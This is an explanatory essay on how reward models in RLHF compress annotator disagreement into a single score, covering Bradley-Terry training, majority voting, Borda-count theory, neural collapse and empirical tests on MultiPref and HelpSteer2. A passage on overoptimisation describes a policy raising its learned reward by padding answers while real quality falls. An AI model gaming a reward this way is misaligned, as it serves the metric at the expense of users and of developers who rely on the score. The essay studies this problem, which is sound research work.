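# Reading annotator disagreement from the hidden states of reward models

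## How a reward model turns many judgments into one score

A reward model is a language model with a scoring head. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people would like better. Chatbot developers train reward models on human comparisons, then use the scores to train or steer a second language model, the policy. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks for which nobody can write down the correct answer, such as deciding how long a reply should be or how firmly to refuse a request. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one of three methods that developers now apply after a language model's initial training, along with imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

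Annotators often disagree about which response is better. The reward model still gives each response a single score, which does not show whether the annotators agreed. One question is whether the internal activations from which the model computes the score contain information about the disagreement. Another is whether recovering any such information would help people who use the score, especially developers who are training a policy and want to know which rewards to distrust.

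### From votes to labels

OpenAI used the classic method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The developers broke each ranking into pairs, so nine ranked responses made 36 comparisons. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The developers describe that as quite high, and it probably is for such an open-ended task, but two contractors still disagreed on more than a quarter of the judgments they shared.

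Such splits are visible only in a dataset with several judgments per pair, such as MultiPref. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses MultiPref to test a method for learning how strongly people prefer a response, reports that it has 10,461 pairs with four judgments each. Two of the judgments come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. One prompt in the dataset asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reproduce parts of two answers to it. The first is 356 words long and goes through a numbered list of factors, while the second says in 53 words that the choice depends on the person's taste. Suppose three of the four annotators preferred the long answer and one preferred the short one.

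A pair of responses is contested when some annotators prefer one response and some prefer the other. If all four annotators judge two correct one-line answers to "What is the capital of Peru?" equally good, they agree, so the pair is not contested. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, which also excludes pairs on which no annotator reported more than a slight preference.

The fourth annotator may have dissented because she was reading on a phone or already knew about jewellery. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything like this that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model. In their example, the hidden context is the income of the users whose feedback trains a college-admissions chatbot. Most of these users come from well-off families and have no interest in the Pell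 Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, and poorer students lose advice they depend on.

The instructions to annotators can be hidden context too. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture receives no indication of which criterion applied to each one. The dataset is old but still widely used. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) counted more than 501 public reward models trained on it as of October 2026.

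The reward model's training data also depends on how the developer handles the votes. Zhang and colleagues report that the standard practice is to take the majority. The necklace pair then becomes a single label, "long beats short", and the dissenting vote is lost before training begins. A developer can instead keep every vote as its own training example, three for the long answer and one for the short. *ResponseRank* draws one of the four votes at random, to imitate ordinary data collection. The label then favours the long answer three times in four, but no single label shows that the annotators disagreed. Strength of preference tends to be lost too, because even when annotators give graded ratings, Lambert notes, developers most often reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected".

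### From labels to scores

To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It says that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, known as the margin:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

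The function σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1.1 gives 75%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 2.3 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the model so as to minimise the average, over all comparisons in the dataset, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response higher and shrinks towards zero as the chosen one pulls ahead.

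The necklace pair shows how the best margin depends on whether the data include every vote or only the majority label. Let m be the margin of the long answer over the short. With all four votes in the data, the pair adds −3 log σ(m) − log σ(−m) to the loss. Each vote for the long answer pushes m up with a force of 1 − σ(m), and the vote for the short answer pushes it down with a force of σ(m). These forces balance when 3(1 − σ(m)) = σ(m), so σ(m) = 3/4, the long answer's share of the vote, and m = log 3, or about 1.10. With only the majority label, nothing pushes m down, so the loss keeps falling as m grows and the pair taken alone has no best margin.

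In practice, the margin stays finite because the same weights must score every other pair in the dataset and developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. If a developer draws one vote at random for each of a thousand pairs like this one, the pushes again balance at a margin of about 1.10, provided the network treats the pairs as alike. Under majority voting, a thousand pairs whose votes split three to one get the same labels as a thousand unanimous pairs.

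The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that annotators disagree by chance. It treats the reward as a fixed number and each label as the toss of a biased coin, so an annotator who disagrees with the others is assumed to share their taste. Zhang and colleagues reject this assumption because they read samples of real disagreements and found that most came from matters such as style and ambiguous prompts.

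Statisticians separate two kinds of uncertainty here. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves: put the necklace question to 400 more annotators of the same sort and about a quarter may still prefer the short answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data, as when a reward model has to score legal advice after training on almost none, and more comparisons would reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that estimate reward uncertainty, gives the standard decomposition:

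Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

Here Y is 1 if an annotator prefers the long answer and 0 if not, and θ stands for the model's weights, which limited data do not fully determine. The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If three equally plausible versions of a reward model all put the chance of "long" at 0.75, the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.1875. If they put it at 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the total is still 0.1875, but 0.042 of it is now epistemic. A developer therefore cannot tell from an overall prediction of 75% whether people are divided or the model is short of data. Collecting more comparisons helps if the model is short of data, but if people are divided, it only measures the division more precisely, unless the new data also record something about who is judging.

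### The hidden state and the scalar head

A reward model starts life as an ordinary language model. Its last layer normally turns internal activations into predictions of the next word. Developers remove that layer and put a scalar head in its place, usually a single linear function. The prompt and response go in together as a string of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each layer computes a vector for each token, and the head reads the last layer's vector at the last token. Call this vector the hidden state, h. The score is

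r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b,

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The margin between the two necklace answers is w · (h_long − h_short), since b cancels.

Zhang and colleagues build their own reward models on the language model Llama-3-8B, in which h has 4,096 entries. The head reduces these to one number, so much of h can change without changing the score. Training usually alters the layers below the head too, so h differs from what the original model would have computed. But it still retains much of what that model learned from a huge amount of human writing, including arguments about taste. So h could plausibly encode something like "readers differ over answers of this kind" even when w carries none of that information into the score.

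To test whether a frozen model's hidden states contain some piece of information, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regression that tries to predict the information from those states. To test for annotator disagreement, one could compute h for both responses in several thousand MultiPref pairs and fit a logistic regression that predicts whether a pair is contested, meaning that its annotators split. Researchers commonly evaluate such a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random contested pair above a random uncontested one. An AUROC of 0.8 means it does so four times out of five, 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues use the same measure for a simpler detector that ignores h and predicts that a pair is contested when the margin is small.

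Some systems that judge responses have no scalar head. In generative reward modelling, developers prompt a language model to compare two responses and write out a verdict. Lambert reports that these judges tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on benchmarks built for reward models.

### What happens to the score

In best-of-N selection, the simplest use of a reward model, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The alternative is to use the scores to train the policy. InstructGPT's developers did this with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more likely. They subtracted from the score a penalty based on the KL divergence between the policy being trained and the starting policy. The KL divergence is zero when two policies give every response the same probability, and it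 grows as those probabilities become more different.

Both uses can magnify a majority preference. If the necklace answers are the two candidates and the long one scores higher, best-of-N returns the long one every time, whether the margin is 0.1 or 10. In training with a penalty, the effect depends on the size of the margin. With a penalty of weight λ, the ideal trained policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A margin of log 3 therefore multiplies the odds of the long answer by 3^(1/λ). At λ = 1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either answer ends up writing the long one three times as often as the short one, which matches the annotators. At λ = 0.25, the ratio is 81 to 1. During PPO, the reward model scores each response separately, so the training signal for the long answer is only its own score, and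 there is no margin to inspect.

Another problem is overoptimisation, which means training or selecting so hard for the learned reward that real quality stops improving or declines. For example, if a reward model has learned to give higher scores to longer answers, a policy can keep raising its score by padding its answers long after readers find them tedious. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy does improve by the reward model's measure, but that measure is wrong.

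Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under best-of-N, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d).

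More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a proxy could deliver grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Neither experiment needed annotator disagreement to produce its result. Gao and colleagues' gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels came from one consistent source. Overoptimisation still appeared, even though there were no contested pairs to detect. Aouad and colleagues did add noise in some runs, enough to reverse 33.6% of the labels, and the same growth law fitted only slightly less well. But they drew that noise from the Bradley-Terry model, with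 one fixed reward behind it. Their simulated annotators share a standard and make random errors in applying it, whereas the annotator who preferred the short necklace answer may well prefer it again if asked another day.

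## What theory says a single score can and cannot carry

The score w · h + b depends only on the part of the hidden state h that lies along w, because the dot product of w with any vector at right angles to it is zero. In Zhang and colleagues' reward models, h has 4,096 entries, so it can vary in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

In a toy model whose hidden state has two entries, the first might measure how good a response is and the second how much readers differ over it. With w = (1, 0), the hidden states (2, 0) and (2, 5) both score 2, but a probe with weights (0, 1) would distinguish them. This shows only that a hidden state has room for information about disagreement. A network with random weights also has 4,095 directions that do not affect the score, and in a trained network those directions might encode the response's language, its length or nothing of interest.

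### What the margin leaves out

Some information about disagreement reaches the score. If the training data keep every vote, the best margin for a pair taken alone is the log odds of the vote, as in the necklace example. But very different populations can produce the same vote.

| Population | Share choosing A | Best margin | Chance that an annotator asked twice gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
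| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone is indifferent and picks at random | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Three-quarters always choose A, a quarter always choose B | 75% | 1.10 | 100% |
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.75 | 75% | 1.10 | 62.5% |

A margin of 0 can therefore mean that people firmly disagree with each other or that nobody cares. A margin of 1.10 can mean that a quarter of people have different tastes from the rest, or that everyone has the same taste but applies it inconsistently, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Asking each annotator twice would distinguish these two cases, but asking more annotators once each would not. In either case, four people chosen at random would split three to one in favour of A 42% of the time.

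A reward model can therefore learn only the vote share from single judgments. If its hidden states also distinguish firm opposition from indifference, it probably learned to do so earlier, from the human writing used in pretraining.

Majority voting makes matters worse by hiding dissent. Suppose three-quarters of people prefer A, and a developer asks four people about each of many such pairs, keeps the majority label and drops the ties. A gets at least three of the four votes 73.8% of the time, and B does 5.1% of the time. A therefore wins about 14.5 times as often as B in the resulting labels, which raises the best margin from 1.10 to 2.68 and the predicted share of people who prefer A from 75% to 94%.

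*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) gives a rough idea, from another field, of what is lost when annotators' votes are reduced to a single label. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part, and annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones. The researchers trained two text classifiers with the same architecture on the same data, one with majority labels and the other with soft labels, which keep the annotators' split as probabilities. The soft-label classifier found 70.6% of the implicit enthymemes, and the majority-label classifier found 60.8%. The two also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not explain the whole gain, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

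### How the score ranks responses that divide people

So far we have considered each pair of responses separately. A reward model has to score many responses at once, so the margin between two of them also depends on how each compares with the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out where the scores end up when hidden context affects the votes. They assume unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. Under these conditions, they prove, the scores rank responses by their Borda count, a quantity named after an old voting rule. It is the average probability that a response beats the others:

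BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b),

where n is the number of responses, p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and a response counts as beating itself half the time. The reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, every response a satisfies

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c).

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for a, and the right side is its actual number of wins. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with more wins needs a higher score.

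One of their examples has three responses. A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer B to C, which raises B's Borda count to 0.60, above A's 0.57, so the reward model ranks B first. Solving the equations above gives B a reward about 0.15 higher than A's, which implies that 46% of people prefer A to B, when 60% actually do. Without C in the data, A's reward would have been 0.41 higher than B's.

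The Borda count also loses information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals the average percentile at which people rank it. In their Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a higher average value than leaving it out, because poorer students gain a lot and the others lose a little. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit and 20% each gain 10. The average gain is 1.2, yet the vote goes four to one against mentioning the grant, and the margin is −1.39. The margin would be the same if the poorer students each gained 1,000. The researchers point out that this is not always a fault, since a system that gave full weight to the strongest feelings could end up serving the most extreme users.

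They checked the theorem on simulated data in which each response was a number a between 0 and 1. A response below 0.8 was worth a to everyone, while one above 0.8 was worth 2a to half of people and nothing to the other half. The scores from ordinary preference training closely followed the Borda count. That count is 0.5 for a response at 0.9, which is worth 0.9 on average but divides people. It is also 0.5 for a response at 0.4, which everyone agrees is mediocre, so a middling score can mean either.

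Real datasets do not meet the theorem's conditions. Annotators usually compare only a few responses to each prompt, and the network has to generalise from those comparisons, so the Borda count describes the scores only approximately.

Disagreement doesn't harm the ranking if it affects all responses alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by average value when hidden context adds independent noise to every response's value, drawn from the same reasonably behaved distribution. The ranking can go wrong when some responses divide people more than others, which is also when a disagreement detector would be useful.

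Their last result rules out a fix that uses comparisons alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the other half, so its average value is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Both populations vote 50–50 however many people the developer asks. Any method that uses only the votes must treat the two alike and will rank the responses wrongly in one of them. A detector trained on votes could therefore learn that people disagree about B, but not how much they stand to gain or lose. (For the same reason, comparisons do not determine how widely the values are spread, which is a problem for reward models that output distributions.)

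### Who disagrees with whom

Pooling the votes also removes the link between one person's judgments, which Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) call "persistent annotator identity" in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Suppose two equal groups judge three responses. One group values A and B at 1 and C at 0, and the other does the reverse. Half of people value each response at 1 and half value it at 0, so the three look the same when considered separately. But a system that gives A and then B gives only the first group responses it values, while one that gives B and then C gives each group a response it values.

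Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues regard this as a problem for sequential tasks such as robot control. They do not think it matters when developers fine-tune a language model on single responses, because the risk of a response depends only on how people value that response.

That is right for one response but not for a pair. In the example, nobody has a preference between A and B, while people are evenly split between B and C. Yet all three responses have the same distribution of values. To predict which pairs are contested, a probe would need the hidden states of both responses, and those would have to reflect what kind of reader likes each one.

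### When no set of scores fits the votes

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match a two-thirds vote, the margin between two scores has to be log 2, or about 0.69, so the three margins would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But margins around a loop always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best a reward model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for each pair.

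Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle of two-thirds votes to introduce a more general result. It concerns the excess loss, which is how far a reward model's average loss lies above that of an ideal predictor that knows every vote share. They split it exactly into two terms:

excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(m))].

Here p is the true vote share for a pair, m is the margin, and p̃ is the average vote share over all pairs with the same representation. The representation is the head's input, which in a reward model is h. The first term, the embedding loss, arises when different responses get the same representation. The second, the agreement cost, arises when no set of scores fits the averaged vote shares p̃.

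In their example, two yes-or-no features describe the three responses. A representation that keeps only one feature gives A and C the same vector, so they must receive the same score, although two-thirds of people prefer C. Keeping both features separates all three responses, but no single score can reproduce the cycle in people's preferences. In both cases, the best scores are equal for all three responses, and the excess loss is about 0.057 for each comparison between different responses. This loss is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

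With the fine representation, a function of two hidden states could reproduce the votes even though no score can, so the hidden states hold information that a scalar cannot. But this standard is easy to meet, because two different texts almost never produce exactly the same 4,096 numbers. A real reward model therefore has almost no embedding loss in this strict sense, whether or not a small probe could read anything useful from its hidden states.

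The agreement cost also does not measure disagreement itself. People split three to one on the necklace pair, but a margin of log 3 fits that vote perfectly, so the cost is zero.

Dong and colleagues also prove that as a representation gains detail, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They tested this tradeoff on simulated votes and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). For the real datasets, they represented the items with off-the-shelf sentence encoders, not a reward model's hidden states. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that a richer representation can be worse.

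If a richer representation only adds detail, the best possible head can ignore the addition and give the same scores as before, so the best attainable fit cannot get worse. If the error is lowest at an intermediate level of detail, that must have another cause, such as the bounds that the proof places on the scores or the way the researchers fitted them. The split itself matters most here, because it shows that better representations cannot remove a conflict between the votes and a single scale.

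The researchers also studied repeated rounds in which a developer refits the reward and then shifts the responses towards those that score highly. Neither source of error is guaranteed to shrink, and the process can settle only when the reward is the same for every response still in use. The total excess loss grew over ten simulated rounds. These results concern repeated retraining and do not show what a single round of reward training does to the hidden state.

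### Whether training keeps or erases disagreement

The loss depends on the hidden states only through w · h. For a chosen response, the gradient with respect to h is −(1 − σ(m))w, so training never directly moves h in the 4,095 directions orthogonal to w. h can still change in those directions, because the same network weights compute all its entries.

If a developer freezes the layers below the head, h does not change at all. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, note that reward models trained in this way have performed competitively, and they derive what one training step does. A step on a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r changes the score of any other response, with hidden state h, by

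η σ(r(y_r) − r(y_c)) · h · (h_c − h_r),

where η is the learning rate. The score rises if h is more closely aligned with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. Opposite votes on the same pair push the head in opposite directions, so the head accumulates the balance of opinion while the hidden states stay as they were. Anything the original language model represented about disagreement is still there for a probe to find.

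In their own experiments, Razin and colleagues trained the whole network of each reward model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, then tested the models on paraphrases. The models with a scalar head ranked every paraphrase correctly, which suggests that their hidden states encode meaning and not just wording. The experiment did not test whether those states also indicate when a question is a matter of taste.

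When developers do train the lower layers, the loss creates an incentive to represent disagreement. If the data keep every vote, a low loss requires narrow score margins on contested pairs and wide ones on clear-cut pairs, so some layer has to compute a quantity that varies with how divided people are. For example, the network might detect questions of taste and shrink the score margin. That quantity could appear in a middle layer and be gone by the last one, where only its effect on the score is needed. Majority labels weaken this incentive because the loss then favours a wide margin even when a quarter of people dissent.

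There is also a reason to expect erasure. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) described how, late in a classifier's training, the last-layer vectors for each class cluster around a single point. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found a similar collapse in networks that predict numbers, using six datasets of robot control, simulated driving and age estimation from photographs. When a network predicted a single number, its last-layer vectors collapsed onto a line along the head's weights. This happened only with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, but a small amount was enough.

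Andriopoulos and colleagues explain this collapse by treating the hidden states as free variables and penalising their size directly. The smallest hidden state h that yields a score s is then s · w/|w|². A component at right angles to w would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best solution has none. They used squared error, but this step also holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, which likewise depends on h only through w · h. In a fully collapsed reward model, a probe on the last layer could recover only the score.

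Reading the hidden states a few layers earlier might not help. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) reports the same collapse below the last layer, most often in layers near the output, and again only with weight decay.

Reward training probably stops well before collapse. The networks that collapsed were small ones or image models, trained with squared error, whereas developers usually train a reward model for a single pass over the data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps in four classifiers, including the language model BERT trained on online comments. The comparison between classifiers and reward models is loose, but it suggests that collapse takes more training than reward models normally get.

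In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten public reward models to score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The researchers then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, with the same settings and the same roughly 77,000 comparisons. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early on, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Further runs suggested that it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference, and reward models built on Qwen, another model family, still differed from the other two after that many.

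These differences survived in the scores, even though the loss acts directly on them. Information in directions that do not affect the score is under less pressure to change, so it seems more likely to survive. But Christian and colleagues measured values, and their result applies to disagreement only if the original language model represented it. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights could erase more of what the original model represented.

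## Do scores differ when annotators disagree?

A reward model that learns from every vote should give contested pairs narrower margins than clear-cut ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether real reward models do this, using pairs that several people had judged. They examined why the annotators disagreed and compared the margins on contested pairs with those on pairs where annotators agreed.

### How often annotators disagree, and over what

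Zhang and colleagues used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair of responses. They choose one or call a tie, and say whether their choice is slightly or significantly better. *ResponseRank* reports that about 26% of all MultiPref annotations are ties. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who score every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues turned those scores into preferences, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and a gap of two or more points as a firm one. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, so they restored these and published the individual ratings.

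By their definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 are contested. These include pairs where annotators firmly preferred opposite responses, which make up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators always agree, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

They then read contested pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten types. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

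| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | The 356-word and 53-word necklace answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two comparisons of regional hot pots, one as a numbered list and one under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
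| Underspecified task | Asked to act as a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | One response rejects physical punishment of pets and the other lists "acceptable" methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One response declines a garbled sum and the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
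| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A flawed answer to a question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences. Their categories are usable but imprecise. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, kappa for the exact set of causes was just under 0.6. They also categorised only the pairs that annotators disagreed on. Many pairs that annotators agreed on must differ in length too, so we can't tell from the 38% figure for verbosity how much a difference in length raises the chance of disagreement.

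### Margins on contested pairs

For each dataset, the researchers trained two Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B, one with aggregated (majority) labels and one with every annotator's label. On HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 ratings directly. They tested each model on 500 held-out pairs. They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), but only on MultiPref, because both models' training data included HelpSteer2.

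The table below shows the average gap between the two responses' scores on pairs where annotators agreed. In an "agreed preference", no annotator preferred the response that the majority rejected. In an "agreed tie", most annotators called a tie. For Skywork and the Bradley-Terry models, the gap is expressed as the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins, so 0.5 means no gap. For Nemotron and the regression models, it is the raw difference in score. The last column is the AUROC of a detector that flags pairs with a small gap as contested.

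| Reward model | Test data | Agreed preference | Agreed tie | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | 0.400 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |
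| Regression, aggregated labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.481 |

None of the eight detectors does better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues describe the margins on contested pairs as similar to those on agreed preferences. That slightly overstates the similarity, at least for the regression model with aggregated labels. Its average margin on contested pairs was 1.22, about halfway between 1.57 on agreed preferences and 0.86 on agreed ties. On the firmly contested pairs, the average was higher, at 1.34.

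This is likely because the margin partly measures how different the two responses are. People seldom feel strongly about a choice between two near-identical answers, so annotators split firmly only when the responses differ visibly, as the necklace answers do. Visibly different responses also tend to get different scores. Two responses that most annotators call a tie are often similar, and the model gives them similar scores.

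With an AUROC below 0.5, such as Nemotron's 0.400, the detector ranks pairs the wrong way round more often than not. A developer could reverse the rule, treating a large margin as the sign of disagreement, and get 0.600, but that detector would be weak and odd to rely on.

Most of these values are also too close to 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing, to mean much. The researchers define the task as finding pairs with "significantly diverging preferences". If those pairs are the firmly contested 11% of MultiPref, the test set has about 55 of them, and the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04. In that case, only Nemotron's result is more than two standard errors below 0.5.

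Agreed ties may pull the figures down. They have the smallest margins, so a detector that flags small margins will flag them first, and each one counts as a mistake if it is in the uncontested class. The paper describes the pairs that should not be flagged as "high-agreement preferences" and does not state whether these include ties. If ties made up a quarter of the uncontested pairs, and a contested pair had a smaller margin than a tie only 35% of the time, an overall AUROC of 0.458 would correspond to 0.494 against agreed preferences alone, and Nemotron's 0.400 would become 0.417. Under these assumptions, the detector would still do no better than chance with the ties removed.

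There is some evidence of the same ordering in another kind of model. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and uses changes in the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward. The modified version gives each pair a "tie" weight, meant to be high when neither response is clearly better. On MultiPref, the weight averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for contested pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that their method captures human disagreement, but the differences are small. The weight is also only a rough proxy for a small margin, because it peaks when a pair's margin is near its running average during training.

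Like reward models with scalar heads, language models that judge pairs in words have trouble recognising disagreement, even though they can declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave one such judge a standard prompt and found that, on MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.1% of agreed preferences, 73.8% of contested pairs and 76.0% of firmly contested ones, but for only 42.6% of pairs that annotators agreed were ties. Where annotators had split over whether a response should comply or refuse, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time.

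### Why keeping every vote did not help

Training on all labels shrank the margins, as theory predicts. On MultiPref, the average predicted probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67 for agreed preferences, but it also fell from 0.66 to 0.58 for agreed ties. The regression model's gaps more than halved for both. AUROC depends only on the order of the margins, so it doesn't change when they all shrink together.

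A reward model can give contested pairs a narrower margin only if it can distinguish them from other pairs by their text. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 1,000 pairs, and annotators are unanimous on 600 of them and evenly split on the other 400. The average vote share for the winning response is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the best margin the model can give all 1,000 pairs is log 4, or about 1.39. If it could distinguish the two groups, it would give the contested pairs a margin of 0 and the unanimous pairs a very wide one.

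The results on MultiPref look like the first case. On an agreed preference, every vote that isn't a tie goes to the same response, so the ideal probability is close to 1. The model trained on all labels gave these preferences an average probability of 0.67. It had apparently learned that people disagree a lot, but not which examples they disagree on.

Epistemic uncertainty can also narrow margins, which makes small margins even harder to interpret. The Bradley-Terry models matched individual annotators' choices only about 65% of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Disagreement limits these figures, since no score can match annotators on both sides of a split. Still, some of the small margins must come from the model's uncertainty rather than from annotator disagreement.

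Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also found that training a Bradley-Terry model on vote shares instead of majority labels shrinks its margins, and that this made its probabilities more realistic on average. They trained both versions on MultiPref and tested them on PPE-P, a separate human-preference benchmark, using the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. The vote-share model scored 0.236 and the majority-label model 0.295. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the majority-label model was overconfident enough to do worse than that baseline. But a model can improve its Brier score just by being less confident about every pair, so the result does not show that the vote-share model lowered its confidence specifically on the pairs where annotators disagree.

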